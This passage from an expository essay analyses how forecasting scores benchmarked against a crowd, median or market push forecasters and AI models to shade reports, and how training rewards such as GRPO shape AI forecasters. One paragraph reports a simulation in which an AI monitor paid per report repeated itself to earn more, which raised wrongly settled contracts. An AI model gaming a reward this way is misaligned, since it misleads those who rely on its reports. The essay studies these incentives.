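This is because the others disagree more often when the event is not going to happen (48% of the time) than when it is (32%). When they disagree, the forecaster is in the middle, where accuracy doesn't improve their score. The event is therefore more likely in the cases where accuracy counts than it is overall, and the forecaster should answer as if one of those cases had occurred. Doing so improves their expected score from −0.0465 to −0.0442. The score is negative either way because the others are often right when they agree, and the forecaster can't see whether they agree.

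This distortion also shrinks in larger crowds, because any one person's forecast is less likely to be the median. The table uses the same signals and 60% belief.

| People in the crowd | Best report against the median | Best report against the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.2% | 57.9% |
| 11 | 64.6% | 59.3% |
| 101 | 60.2% | 59.9% |

The direction of the misreporting depends on the signals. If high signals were as reliable as low ones, for example with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the others would disagree equally often whether or not the event was going to happen, and the best report would be 60%. If disagreement were more common when the event was going to happen, the best report would be below 60%. A forecaster who doesn't know how the others' evidence works therefore can't tell which way to misreport, and has little reason to report anything other than their belief.

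### Two standards of truthfulness

Witkowski and colleagues separate two standards that earlier work on forecasting payments often treated as one. Under the weaker standard, honesty must be best when the forecaster treats the others' reports as constants. They call this truthfulness for *immutable beliefs*, because learning those reports would not change her mind. Under the stronger, *robust* standard, honesty must be best for every possible relationship between the others' reports and the outcome.

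They illustrate the gap with a payment equal to another person's report multiplied by the forecaster's own Brier-based score. If the other report is constant, it only rescales a proper score, so the forecaster does best by reporting honestly. But if she thinks the other person knows the outcome and will report 100% or 0% accordingly, she expects to earn nothing when the event does not happen. She should therefore report 100%, whatever probability she assigns to the event.

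When the crowd has an odd number of forecasters, a median that includes the forecaster's own forecast meets the weaker standard, apart from the ties. It fails the stronger standard for a similar reason. Her score is zero whenever her forecast is the median, and whether it is the median can depend on the outcome.

Although a self-inclusive median fails the robust standard, some forecasters should still report truthfully under it. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, one well-informed forecaster believes the probability is 80%, and three rookies each report either 70% or 30%. If the benchmark were the median of all four reports, the well-informed forecaster should report exactly 80%. The median is the same for any report of hers above 70%, and if she went below 70% she would lose more accuracy than she could recover by moving the benchmark. With a self-inclusive mean, she should report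 about 75%.

Leaving the forecaster out of the median meets the robust standard, because her report can't change the benchmark. Witkowski and colleagues apply the same principle to a contest with a single prize, awarded by lottery among n forecasters. Each forecaster's chance of winning starts at 1/n and rises or falls by 1/n times the difference between her score and the others' average score. If two forecasters report 70% and 40%, the one who reports 70% wins with probability 63.5% if the event happens and 33.5% if it does not. If she believes 70%, her overall chance is 54.5%, and reporting 60% instead would reduce it to 54.0%.

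The lottery's drawback is that the less accurate forecaster often wins. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic contest can make honest reporting strictly the best strategy, so some randomness is unavoidable. For a contest with many independent events, they hold a lottery for each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The probability of picking the best forecaster approaches 1 as the number of events grows.

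### The median of the scores

*A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, 2020) gives the formula for the *Accuracy Score* used by the forecasting site Good Judgment Open. For each day a forecaster has an active forecast, the site takes their Brier score and subtracts the median of all active forecasters' Brier scores, including their own. It then averages these differences and multiplies the average by the share of days the forecaster took part. Negative scores are good, but the signs below are reversed so that higher is still better.

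For a yes-or-no question with an odd number of forecasters, this benchmark equals the score of the median report. If the event happens, higher reports have lower Brier losses, so ranking people by loss reverses their ranking by report. If the event does not happen, the two rankings have the same order. Either way, the same person is in the middle of both rankings. All the results for odd crowds therefore carry over, including the range of reports that score zero.

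With an even number of forecasters, the median score can differ from the score of the median report. Schuler and colleagues give an example in which two people report 75%, two report 25%, and the event happens. Good Judgment Open adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so the losses are 0.125, 0.125, 1.125 and 1.125, with a median of 0.625. The median report, 50%, has a loss of 0.5. As with means, averaging the two middle scores gives a benchmark that is easier to beat than the score of the two middle reports' average.

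Scoring against the median of the crowd's scores also removes the incentive to shade. Let m be the middle report among the other forecasters and U the next one above it. For a report between m and U, the benchmark is the mean of the forecaster's own score and the middle person's, and including one's own score in a mean does not change which report is best. For a report above U, the benchmark is fixed, so honesty is best there too. With m at 50% and U at 54%, a forecaster who believes 53% expects a relative score, using the single squared error, of 0.00045 from an honest report and 0.00040 from the 52% that was best against the median report. In an even crowd where the others' reports are fixed, an honest report has a strictly better expected score than any other, even for someone in the middle.

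Forecasters still have an incentive to misreport when reports are sealed and informative, although it is weaker. With an even number of forecasters, having one of the two middle reports halves the weight on a forecaster's own score instead of reducing it to zero. With four forecasters and the same signals as before, a forecaster who believes the probability is 60% does best by reporting 64.0%.

The equivalence between the median report and the median score also fails when a question has more than two possible answers, and reporting honestly can then be a poor choice even if everyone can see every report. Suppose three forecasters are predicting an election with three candidates. One rival gives the candidates 80%, 10% and 10%, and the other gives them 10%, 80% and 10%. The scored forecaster believes the probabilities are 40%, 40% and 20%.

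If either of the first two candidates wins, one rival scores very well, the other scores very badly, and the forecaster falls in between, with a relative score of zero. The forecaster's accuracy therefore affects their relative score only if the third candidate wins. In that case an honest report beats the median loss by 0.50, so its expected relative score is 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.10. A report of 10%, 10% and 80% still scores zero if one of the first two wins, but it beats the median by 1.40 if the third does. Its expected relative score is 0.28, nearly three times as high, even though the forecaster considers it badly wrong. The example is extreme because the crowd is tiny and divided, but it shows that the proof for odd crowds depends on having only two outcomes.

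### Why Good Judgment Open's rule was called improper

Sempere and Lawsen prove that the scoring rule on Good Judgment Open is not proper, but their proof concerns a different problem, the participation rate. If a question that could have run for a year resolves after two weeks, someone who forecast throughout those two weeks is counted as having participated for 100% of the question. The same two weeks would count for only 2/52 of the score if the question ran the full year. Early forecasts therefore carry much more weight when the event happens quickly.

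In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, in which case the question resolves as "yes". Otherwise it resolves as "no" at the end of the year. A forecaster who reports r for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards has an expected loss of

0.1 × (1 − r)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × r².

The loss is lowest at r = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.0346), or about 74%, although the forecaster believes the probability is 10%. The distortion can be larger with a shorter early period. Sempere and Lawsen calculate that a belief of 1% could justify entering a number that rounds to 100%.

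The argument ignores the crowd's score, so self-inclusion plays no part in it. This simplification is exact for a forecaster whose report stays outside the middle of the crowd, but wrong for one who is the median of an odd-sized crowd. That forecaster scores zero for the day whatever they report while they remain the median, so they have no reason to exaggerate unless doing so moves them out of the middle.

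A forecaster can also gain much more from the timing flaw than from shading in a typical even crowd. In the example, reporting 74% instead of 10% reduces the expected loss from 0.081 to 0.026. This gain of 0.056 is about 400 times the most a forecaster could gain by shading when the two middle forecasts are 4 points apart.

Sempere and Lawsen cite a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office. The site's consensus started out too high, as would be expected from the flaw, but one question is weak evidence, and they doubt that forecasters were exploiting the flaw deliberately. Good Judgment, the company that runs the site, told them it already knew about the problem. It had raised the problem during the US government forecasting tournament in which its founders competed, but other participants voted against a correction. The company's professional forecasters use a separate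 platform with a proper scoring rule.

Sempere and Lawsen propose weighting each day by the question's scheduled length, so that a forecast for two weeks of a one-year question always counts for 2/52. In the example, the early weeks then have the same weight whether or not the event happens, and the best report is 10%. Metaculus already did this in its 2022 tables. When a four-day question about the stock market resolves on the third day, every forecaster receives a zero for the fourth day, which counts in their average.

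## Unequal weights, copies and the effective size of the crowd

In an unweighted mean of n people's forecasts, changing one forecast by a point moves the mean by 1/n of a point if nobody else reacts. But many crowd forecasts give newer reports extra weight, some participants copy the crowd, and one person or AI model may supply several reports. A participant in a crowd of 100 can therefore have as much influence as one of 20 people whose independent forecasts are weighted equally.

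What matters for the incentive is the *effective weight*, v, which is how far the benchmark moves for each point of change in the report, counting everything else that moves with it. Under the Brier score, the earlier condition for the best report holds with v in place of w:

r − p = v(A − p).

If the remaining weight belongs to reports that don't respond to the forecaster's, and their mean is m, the best report is (p + vm)/(1 + v). The forecaster has the same incentive as one of 1/v people in a plain mean, so 1/v is the effective size of the crowd for that forecaster. This size can be very different for two members of the same crowd.

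### Recency weights

Metaculus builds its Community Prediction from each person's latest forecast and gives newer forecasts more weight. With the forecasts numbered from oldest to newest, forecast i has a weight proportional to e^√i. The newest of 100 forecasts has about 5.4% of the total weight, and the newest of 400 has about 2.6%. Quadrupling the crowd roughly halves the newest forecaster's share, whereas in a plain mean it would cut the share to a quarter.

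If an organiser used these weights in a mean, the newest of a hundred forecasters, believing 70% when the others average 40%, would do best to report 68.5%, compared with 69.7% in a plain mean. They would also gain about 27 times as much from shading their forecast.

The number of people who have answered a question can further overstate the crowd's effective size, because withdrawn forecasts no longer count. By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster updates or reaffirms it. If a hundred people have answered but only 25 forecasts are still active, the newest has 11.7% of the weight.

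A high weight just after submission may not last. As a Metaculus employee explains in *Wisdom of the Crowd vs the Best of the Best of the Best*, the weight depends on a forecast's place in the order, not on its age. Suppose someone submits once, and the other 99 people then update one after another at a steady pace. The forecast slides from newest to oldest and holds each of the hundred weights in turn, so its average weight is exactly 1%. If the organiser averages the relative Brier score over time, the best constant report moves this fraction of the way to the others' mean:

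(average of w − average of w²)/(1 − average of w²).

Here the fraction is 0.97%, slightly less than the 1/101 (about 0.99%) for a plain mean. Recency weights therefore strengthen the incentive mainly for people who update often enough to keep their forecasts among the most recent. They also matter when a contest scores everyone at a single moment, because someone can submit just before it.

The Community Prediction is a median, so a forecaster's weight affects it differently than it would affect a mean. The weighted median is the report at which the total weight, added up from the lowest report, reaches 50%. If a forecaster with weight w reports a very low number, w is counted first and the others need to add only 50% − w. If the forecaster reports a very high number, the others have to supply the full 50%. The forecaster can move the benchmark between the reports at which these two totals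 are reached.

This band runs from about the 49.5th to the 50.5th percentile of the others' weight if the forecaster's weight is 1%, and from about the 47th to the 53rd if it is 5.4%. If the others' weight is spread evenly over forecasts from 20% to 60%, the forecaster can move the median within a range of 0.4 percentage points in the first case and 2.3 in the second.

As in an odd crowd with equal weights, the forecaster scores zero anywhere inside the band and faces a fixed benchmark outside it. Honest reporting therefore remains optimal when the others' reports are fixed, and extra weight only widens the range of reports that tie with the honest one. Recency weights also remove the incentive to shade in an even crowd, because with weights of e^√i no group of forecasts can hold exactly half the total, by the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem. When reports are sealed and informative, however,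 a wider band makes the forecaster more likely to be the median, which causes the distortion in that case.

This matters to an organiser who scores people against a published crowd forecast of this kind, but it doesn't affect the Peer score, which doesn't use the Community Prediction. Weighting forecasters by past accuracy, as the now retired Metaculus Prediction did, creates a similar problem. If the crowd forecast is a mean weighted this way, the people whose reports the organiser trusts most have the strongest incentive to shade them.

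### Imitators

Copying the crowd is a good strategy for someone who knows little about a question. Sempere and Lawsen report that one of them, a top-50 Metaculus forecaster, thought a new user could reach the top 100 within a few months under the site's old points system just by entering the community median.

Suppose c of the n forecasters always report the current crowd mean, A. The sum of all the reports is then cA plus the sum of the independent reports. It also equals nA, so

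(n − c)A = sum of the independent reports.

If c of the n forecasters are copiers, the crowd forecast is the mean of the n − c independent reports, so each of those reports has an effective weight of 1/(n − c). In a crowd of 100 with 80 copiers, each of the other 20 forecasters has a weight of 5%, the same as in a crowd of 20 with no copiers.

More generally, if the others' mean moves by k for each unit of change in one forecaster's report, then

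v = w + (1 − w)k.

With the 80 copiers, k is 80/99 × 5%, or about 4%, which again gives v = 5%. This assumes that the copiers update their forecasts as the crowd average changes. Sempere and Lawsen suspect that people lazy enough to copy the average on many questions rarely update afterwards. A copy of last month's crowd forecast doesn't respond to today's report, so it counts as a fixed report.

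A forecaster's best report can be much further from her belief when others regard her as an expert and adjust their forecasts to hers. Suppose that one of ten forecasters believes 70%, that the others will average 40% if she reports 70%, and that each of them will go down by a quarter of a point for every point she lowers her report. Her effective weight in the crowd average is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 32.5%, and her best report is 60.2%, compared with 67.3% if the others didn't follow her. Shading her report to 60.2% raises her expected relative score by 12%, from 0.0729 to 0.0815. Without followers, the best she could do is raise it by 1%.

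A leave-one-out benchmark doesn't solve this problem. It removes the forecaster's own weight, but the others still respond to the forecaster's report, so the effective weight is k. The expert's best report against the mean of the other nine is 62%. In the crowd with 80 copiers, leaving the forecaster out reduces the effective weight only from 5% to 4%. Using the mean of the others' scores as the benchmark has the same weakness, because followers who believe a misleading report score worse.

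The organiser can prevent this by fixing the benchmark before anyone can react. Metaculus's *spot* scores largely do this. According to the Metaculus Scores FAQ, they count only the forecasts standing at one moment, normally when the site first reveals the Community Prediction. Nobody can have copied a crowd forecast they haven't seen, although people may still have reacted to each other's comments.

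Others can also respond in the opposite direction. Someone who wants the crowd mean to equal their own belief, like the participants in Peker's experiment, will offset any change another forecaster makes. If they can offset it fully, v is zero and the other forecaster should report honestly.

Copying gives independent forecasters more influence over a mean, but it can take away all their influence over a median. If 80 of a hundred people have copied a median of 40%, no single independent forecaster can move the median, because more than half of the reports are at 40%. The copiers have no reason to move either, since the number they are copying hasn't changed. The crowd forecast can therefore stay at 40% even when new evidence appears.

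### Many reports from one source

A person who controls d of the n accounts and enters the same report in each has an effective weight of d/n in a plain mean. These accounts all get the same relative score, so the report that is best for one account is best for all of them.

An AI model can have the same kind of influence if many people submit its forecasts. If d of the crowd's n reports come from the model, a user who edits the model's answer before submitting it changes only one report, so that user's weight is 1/n. A developer who retrains the model changes all d reports, so the developer's weight is d/n, which is the weight that matters for training.

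Adding people reduces the distortion only if it lowers the source's share of the crowd average. If a tenth of all participants submit the same model's forecast, its effective weight is 10% whether the crowd has a hundred members or ten thousand. Under the Brier score, the best report in both cases is one eleventh of the way from the source's belief to the others' average. Under the log score, the shift can be far larger. When the belief is 50% and the others average 2%, the best report is 45% for a single member of a crowd of a hundred, but 29% for a source that supplies ten of the hundred reports.

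Leaving out only the report being scored barely helps, because the other copies remain in the benchmark. With ten copies in a crowd of a hundred, the effective weight falls from 10% to 9/99, or 9.1%. The organiser has to leave out every report from the same source. Using the mean of the other reports' scores as the benchmark is more robust. If d of the n reports are copies from one forecaster, the scores of the other copies cancel part of the score of the one being assessed. This multiplies the incentive by (n − d)/(n − 1) without changing the best report.

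The organiser can also merge the copies. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Market Is the Reward*, argue that agreement among copies of one agent should count as a single source. Merging ten copies in a crowd of a hundred leaves 91 reports, so the source's weight drops from 10% to 1.1%. Similarly, when Aitchison and colleagues combine AI forecasters, they average repeated samples from each model before weighting the models, so drawing more samples from a model doesn't increase its influence.

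Chen and colleagues also simulated markets in which an AI monitor earned money for reporting evidence. When the sponsor paid for each report instead of for new evidence, the monitor repeated itself, and wrongly settled contracts rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per simulated world. The experiment concerned payments for evidence, not crowd benchmarks, but it suggests that counting every report separately will encourage duplicates.

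A single operator can supply a large share of the entries in a real contest. Metaculus supplied 62 of the 173 bots (36%) in a forecasting tournament it ran in early 2026. Those bots were not copies, since they used different AI models, and Metaculus was not competing for the prizes. The tournament also used Peer scores. But an operator who moved that many reports together, and was scored against the mean of all the bots, would have the same incentive as one person in a crowd of about three.

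Metaculus leaves bots out of all its aggregates by default and labels any aggregate that includes them. When a bot is compared with the default Community Prediction, its own forecast is therefore not part of the benchmark. This exclusion presumably doesn't cover people who submit an AI model's forecasts from their own accounts.

The table applies the Brier formula to a forecaster who believes the probability is 70% when the other independent reports average 40%. The benchmark in every row is a mean.

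| Situation | Effective weight | Effective crowd size | Best report | Gain from shading, per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 100, equal weights | 1% | 100 | 69.7% | 0.000009 |
| Newest of 400, recency weights | 2.6% | 38.5 | 69.2% | 0.00006 |
| One of 20 independents among 80 copiers | 5% | 20 | 68.6% | 0.00020 |
| Newest of 100, recency weights | 5.4% | 18.5 | 68.5% | 0.00024 |
| Source of 10 reports in 100 | 10% | 10 | 67.3% | 0.00074 |
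| Source of 62 reports in 173 | 35.8% | 2.8 | 62.1% | 0.0055 |

### When the whole crowd is one model

The effective weight reaches 100% when every report comes from the same source. This can happen in AI training, where developers often have a model answer the same question several times and then reward the better answers. If the benchmark is the average of those answers, it consists entirely of the model's own forecasts.

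Suppose the developer draws N samples and rewards each one with its relative Brier score against their mean. The spread identity implies that the average reward is minus the spread, whatever the outcome. With samples of 70% and 40%, the rewards are 0.1125 and −0.1575 if the event happens, and −0.1875 and 0.1425 if it does not. Both pairs average −0.0225, which is minus the spread.

What the model learns depends on how the training method uses these rewards. If it credits each sample with its own reward, the model still learns to be accurate, because the more accurate sample gets the higher reward. The rewards also pull each sample toward the others. Suppose the true probability is 70%, the developer draws eight samples, and the model currently averages 40%. The report with the highest expected reward is then 66.7%. Once the average has risen to 66.7%, the best report is 69.6%. The pull slows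 the model's progress, but the model still ends up at 70%, the only point where the best report equals the average.

If the method instead gives every sample the group's total as its reward, the model can raise that reward only by reducing the spread. The total doesn't depend on accuracy, so a model that answers 3% to every question gets the maximum reward of zero, the same as a model that always gives the right probability.

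Such training could also remove useful spread among the forecasts. The system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) averages ten forecasts per question because the average has a better Brier score than a single forecast, and for a given set of forecasts this improvement exactly equals the spread. If the samples are typically ten percentage points from their mean, the spread is 0.01. That is substantial, since Nechepurenko and Shuvalov expect an advantage of only about 0.01 to 0.03 over a well-traded market.

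### Subtracting the mean reward

*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a common training method, also compares samples with their group, but it subtracts the mean reward from each sample's reward instead of scoring the mean report. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used a variant of GRPO to train an open-weight model on 7,076 resolved questions about news events. For each question, they drew eight forecasts, scored them with a proper scoring rule, and subtracted the mean of all eight scores from each.

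That mean includes the sample's own score, so the result is 7/8 of what a leave-one-out baseline would give. Including it only rescales the incentive, as with the mean score in a tournament. The version trained with the Brier score improved from 0.1861 to 0.1648 on questions not used in training.

Subtracting the mean reward would even remove the distortion caused by the self-inclusive benchmark. If all the samples share one benchmark, its score appears in every reward and in their mean, so it cancels. With samples of 70% and 40% and an event that happens, the rewards of 0.1125 and −0.1575 have a mean of −0.0225, and subtracting it leaves 0.135 and −0.135. Starting from the plain Brier scores gives the same two numbers. The pull toward agreement therefore remains only if the developer uses the rewards as they are, subtracts a baseline from outside the group, or gives each sample its own benchmark,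 for example by adding the samples one at a time to a crowd of human forecasts.

Standard GRPO also divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is less harmless. Turtel and colleagues leave this step out because it makes the size of the reward depend on which forecasts the model happened to produce, and they want to keep the incentives of the proper score.

Dividing by the standard deviation can make training favour the less accurate forecast. Suppose an event has a 30% chance, and the model produces forecasts of 20% and 22%. After subtracting the mean score, the 22% forecast gets 0.0158 if the event happens and −0.0042 if it does not. Its expected value is 0.3 × 0.0158 − 0.7 × 0.0042 = 0.0018, so training correctly favours it. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the two scores to 1 and −1, and the expected value becomes 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so training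 now favours the 20% forecast. When the samples are close together, the division pushes the model toward 0% for any event with less than a 50% chance and toward 100% for any event with more. This distortion is much larger than shading and is not caused by self-inclusion.

### Rewards that use a market price

Many recent methods for training AI forecasters don't use a crowd in the reward. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search for evidence on more than 2,100 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, using a Brier score as the reward. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) evaluates its models by simulating one-share bets on Polymarket at the last quoted price. None of the models had a better Brier score than the market, but all of them made a simulated profit. A simulated bet can't move the price,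 so each model's effective weight in the market price is zero.

*Forecast-Dojo* (2026) comes closer to a relative score. It measures the log of the agent's probability for the actual outcome minus the log of the market's probability at the time. The agent forecasts replayed events, so its forecasts can't affect the recorded price, and the measure would be safe to use as a reward. The exception is a small distortion near zero, where it treats any probability below 0.1% as 0.1%.

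Some developers use the market price as the training target. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports that models learn better when prices from high-volume markets replace outcomes, which are noisy. A survey by Xu et al. (2026), *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, describes the choice between outcomes and prices as a trade-off between variance and bias, since prices may reflect herding, thin trading or participants' errors. A historical price doesn't include the model's own forecast, but the model now scores best by reporting its estimate of the price instead of its belief about the event.

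*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a model trained only on market predictions will have difficulty surpassing the market. It recommends using outcomes as well, and one of its suggestions is to add a penalty for the distance between the model's forecast and the market's. The distance is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If the main reward is the log score, the penalty has strength λ, and the developer measures the divergence from the market's forecast m to the model's, the expected reward is, up to a constant,

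p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r) + λ[m ln r + (1 − m) ln(1 − r)].

This is 1 + λ times the expected log score of a forecaster whose probability is (p + λm)/(1 + λ), so the best report is (p + λm)/(1 + λ). The formula for shading under the Brier score is the same, with the effective weight in place of λ. At λ = 0.1, a model whose own estimate is 70% should report 67.3% when the market is at 40%, like one member of an equally weighted crowd of ten. The developer chose this pull toward the crowd, and it doesn't shrink as more traders join the market.

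The benchmark is no longer fixed if a model learns by trading in a live market. Chen and colleagues point out that a trading agent's return depends on both the agent and the market, because participants' actions produce the prices. A small trader can still treat the price as given. But if many accounts run the same model and the developer trains it on their combined results, the model's effective weight depends on the total share of money those accounts control.

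## What happens to the crowd forecast when everyone adjusts

When an organiser scores everyone against the same crowd mean, all those who disagree with it have a reason to shade their reports, so the others' reports no longer stay fixed. Under the Brier score with equal weights, if the forecasters know one another's beliefs, their reports move closer together but the mean is the same as under honest reporting. The mean changes if the weights are unequal, only some people shade, or nobody can see the others' reports.

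### When everyone knows everyone's beliefs

Suppose the forecasters know one another's beliefs and still disagree, perhaps because they interpret the same evidence differently. In a Nash equilibrium, each report is the best reply to all the others. A forecaster i with belief pᵢ and weight wᵢ therefore meets the one-person condition, rᵢ − pᵢ = wᵢ(A − pᵢ), which rearranges to

rᵢ = (1 − wᵢ)pᵢ + wᵢA.

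With equal weights, wᵢ is 1/n. Averaging both sides over the crowd gives A = (1 − 1/n) × (mean belief) + A/n, so A equals the mean belief. Each report's distance from the mean is then

rᵢ − A = (1 − 1/n)(pᵢ − A).

In the two-person example, beliefs of 70% and 40% lead to reports of 62.5% and 47.5%, and the mean is still 55%. The first person's best report was 60% when the second person reported 40%. It is now closer to their belief of 70% because the second person has moved up to 47.5%.

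The two people could also reach this equilibrium by trial and error. If they start with honest reports and each keeps making the best reply to the other's last report, they move to 60% and 50%, then to 63.3% and 46.7%, then to 62.2% and 47.8%, and so on toward 62.5% and 47.5%. They never agree because each best reply still depends mostly on the person's own belief. By contrast, *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (Carvalho and Larson, 2012) combines opinions as if experts kept averaging their latest views with their peers' until everyone agreed. That method brings three experts at 90%, 5% and 20% to about 31.8%. If the same three people instead shaded their reports because they were scored against their mean, they would report 72.8%, 16.1% and 26.1%, and the mean would stay at 38.3%.

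Each person in the two-person example expects a score of 0.0225 if both are honest, but only 0.0169 in equilibrium, when both shade. The benchmark is the same in both cases, but each expects their own report to be less accurate when they shade it. Neither can fix this alone, because reporting honestly while the other still shades would lower their expected score to 0.0127. In a crowd of n, if everyone shades, each forecaster's expected score is lower than if everyone were honest by a fraction of 1/n², which is a quarter for two people and 1% for ten.

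### Who is hurt when the mean is unharmed

This equilibrium doesn't harm readers who use only the mean, but those who treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty will be too confident. The spread of forecasts is (1 − 1/n)² times what it would be if everyone reported honestly, or 64% as large in a crowd of five and 98% as large in a crowd of a hundred.

Some AI developers already use disagreement among forecasters to measure uncertainty. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to turn a single forecast into a range of possible probabilities, and used the range's width to measure uncertainty. Yes-or-no outcomes alone can't teach the model how wide the range should be, so it also learns from histograms of human forecasts on Metaculus. If shading had narrowed those histograms, the model would have learned ranges that were too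 narrow. Metaculus's Peer score gives forecasters no reason to shade, but the same method would be risky with data from small contests that use a self-inclusive mean.

Disagreement can be a poor guide even when forecasters don't shade their forecasts. *When AI Advisors Agree* (Ramdowar, 2026) compared the forecasts of seven AI investment frameworks with 928 later returns, and disagreement mainly showed which assets were hard to forecast. The frameworks' average error rose from 10.31 percentage points in the quarter of cases with the least disagreement to 21.05 in the quarter with the most, while the error from predicting no change rose by a similar amount, from 9.89 to 21.15.

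Shading would not affect a ranking like this one, because every case had seven forecasts and the spread would shrink by the same factor each time. It can change the ranking when crowds differ in size. If the beliefs of five people have a standard deviation of 12 points, their reports will have a standard deviation of 9.6. If the beliefs of a hundred people have a standard deviation of 10 points, their reports will have a standard deviation of 9.9, so the hundred will appear to disagree more than the five although they disagree less.

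Shading also misleads anyone trying to identify individual experts. Suppose five people believe 90%, 80%, 40%, 40% and 40%, and the true probability is 80%. If everyone reports honestly, the second person has the best expected Brier score. In equilibrium, the first two report 83.6% and 75.6%, which are 3.6 and 4.4 points from the truth, so the first person has the better expected score despite being overconfident.

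A reader who knows the crowd size can undo the shading by multiplying each report's distance from the mean by n/(n − 1). This recovers the forecasters' beliefs if everyone shaded by the optimal amount, but it exaggerates their disagreement if they reported honestly.

Readers who *extremise* the crowd forecast (move it further from a starting probability) by applying a fixed factor to the mean get the same answer from the adjusted reports as they would from people's true beliefs. They can still go wrong if they combine the individual reports in a different way. For example, if two people believe 98% and 50%, the odds pool of their beliefs is 87.5%. In equilibrium they report 86% and 62%, and the odds pool of those reports is 76%.

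### Unequal weights

With unequal weights, the crowd forecast itself changes. Multiplying each equilibrium report by its weight and adding them up gives

A = [sum of wᵢ(1 − wᵢ)pᵢ] + A × [sum of wᵢ²].

Because the weights add up to 1, this becomes

A = [sum of wᵢ(1 − wᵢ)pᵢ] / [sum of wᵢ(1 − wᵢ)].

Each belief therefore counts in proportion to wᵢ(1 − wᵢ) instead of wᵢ. Forecasters with large weights shade more, so their beliefs lose influence.

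Suppose an expert with a weight of 0.5 believes 90%, and five other people with weights of 0.1 each believe 50%. The honest crowd forecast is 70%. In equilibrium the expert's belief counts for 0.25 and the others' for 0.09 each, so the crowd forecast is

(0.25 × 90% + 0.45 × 50%)/0.70 = 64.3%.

When everyone adjusts, the expert reports 77.1% and the others report 51.4%, which reduces the expert's share of influence over the crowd forecast from 50% to 36%. If the organiser chose the weights well and 70% is the right probability, the crowd's expected Brier loss rises by 0.0033.

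Giving the expert more weight helps less than the organiser might expect. At a weight of 0.8, the expert's belief has only 45% of the influence, and no forecaster's belief can have more than half. If one forecaster has weight w, their belief counts for w(1 − w). Each of the others has a weight of at most 1 − w, so their beliefs together count for at least as much.

With two forecasters, the weights don't affect the equilibrium crowd forecast, because w(1 − w) is the same for both. If an organiser gives 90% of the weight to someone who believes 90% and 10% to someone who believes 50%, honest reports would produce a crowd forecast of 86%, but the equilibrium forecast is 70%, the plain average of the two beliefs.

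The log score can move a plain mean even when the weights are equal. For two people, multiplying together their conditions for the best report cancels the reports and leaves

(odds of A)² = (odds of p₁) × (odds of p₂).

The crowd forecast is therefore the odds pool of the two beliefs, even though the organiser averages probabilities. If the beliefs are 50% and 2%, the reports are 21.3% and 3.7%. Their mean is 12.5%, less than half the 26% that honest reports would give. The effect is much smaller in a large crowd, which is consistent with Johnstone's near-honest equilibrium. If one person believes 50% and ninety-nine believe 2%, the adjustments lower the crowd forecast from 2.48% to about 2.43%.

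### Sealed reports and a shared prior

When reports are sealed, forecasters have to shade toward what they expect the others to report. Suppose everyone starts from the same probability, the *prior* μ, and then receives private evidence. A forecaster whose evidence raises their belief from 50% to 80% should expect the others' evidence to point the same way on average, but less strongly.

Let ρ be the fraction of each forecaster's deviation from the prior that they expect the others to share on average. If ρ is 0.5 and the prior is 50%, the forecaster at 80% expects the others' beliefs to average 65%. When people's evidence is related only through the outcome, ρ equals the others' average belief if the event happens minus their average belief if it does not. For the rookies in Witkowski and colleagues' example, these averages are 58% and 42%, so ρ is 0.16.

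To find the equilibrium under the Brier score with equal weights, suppose everyone reports μ + s(p − μ), where s is the fraction of their deviation that they keep. A forecaster then expects the others' reports to average μ + ρs(p − μ). The formula for the best sealed report then gives

(1 + w)[μ + s(p − μ)] = p + w[μ + ρs(p − μ)].

Subtracting (1 + w)μ from both sides and dividing by p − μ leaves (1 + w)s = 1 + wρs, so

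s = 1/[1 + w(1 − ρ)].

For n = 10 and ρ = 0.5, s is 1/1.05, or about 0.95. With a prior of 50%, someone who believes 80% reports 78.6%. If the ten beliefs average 70%, the crowd forecast is 69.0%.

When forecasters know each other's beliefs, those above the mean adjust their forecasts down and those below it adjust up, so the changes cancel. When reports are sealed, everyone adjusts toward the prior instead. If most of the evidence points the same way, most of these changes go in the same direction, and the crowd mean moves toward the prior.

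| People in the crowd | Spread remaining, beliefs known | Distance of the mean from the prior remaining, sealed, ρ = 0.5 | Spread remaining, sealed, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 80% | 64% |
| 5 | 64% | 91% | 83% |
| 10 | 81% | 95% | 91% |
| 100 | 98% | 99.5% | 99% |

In the well-known economic model from Morris and Shin's *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), people want to match an unknown quantity but also stay close to what others do. Each person's best action is a weighted average of their own estimate and the action they expect from others. If the weight on others is w/(1 + w), this is the rule for the best sealed report, and the model's equilibrium gives the shrinkage factor above, with public information serving as the prior.

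Morris and Shin also found that better public information can make people's actions less accurate. In their model, this happens only if the weight on others is more than one half, and here that weight, w/(1 + w), is always less. A self-inclusive benchmark therefore makes forecasters rely too much on public information, but not so much that improving it would make the average report less accurate.

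### Correcting a mean that is too close to the prior

Even when forecasts are honest, their mean usually gives shared evidence too much weight, as Peker observed, and shading sealed forecasts makes this worse. Suppose ten people estimate the chance that a biased coin will land heads on its next flip. They all see the same ten sample flips, five of them heads, and each sees ten more in private. Overall, 70% of the private flips are heads.

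Of the 110 flips, 68.2% are heads. The mean of people's honest estimates is only 60%, because each person gives equal weight to the shared and private flips. With ρ at 0.5, shading lowers the mean to 59.5%, so most of the error would remain even if everyone were honest.

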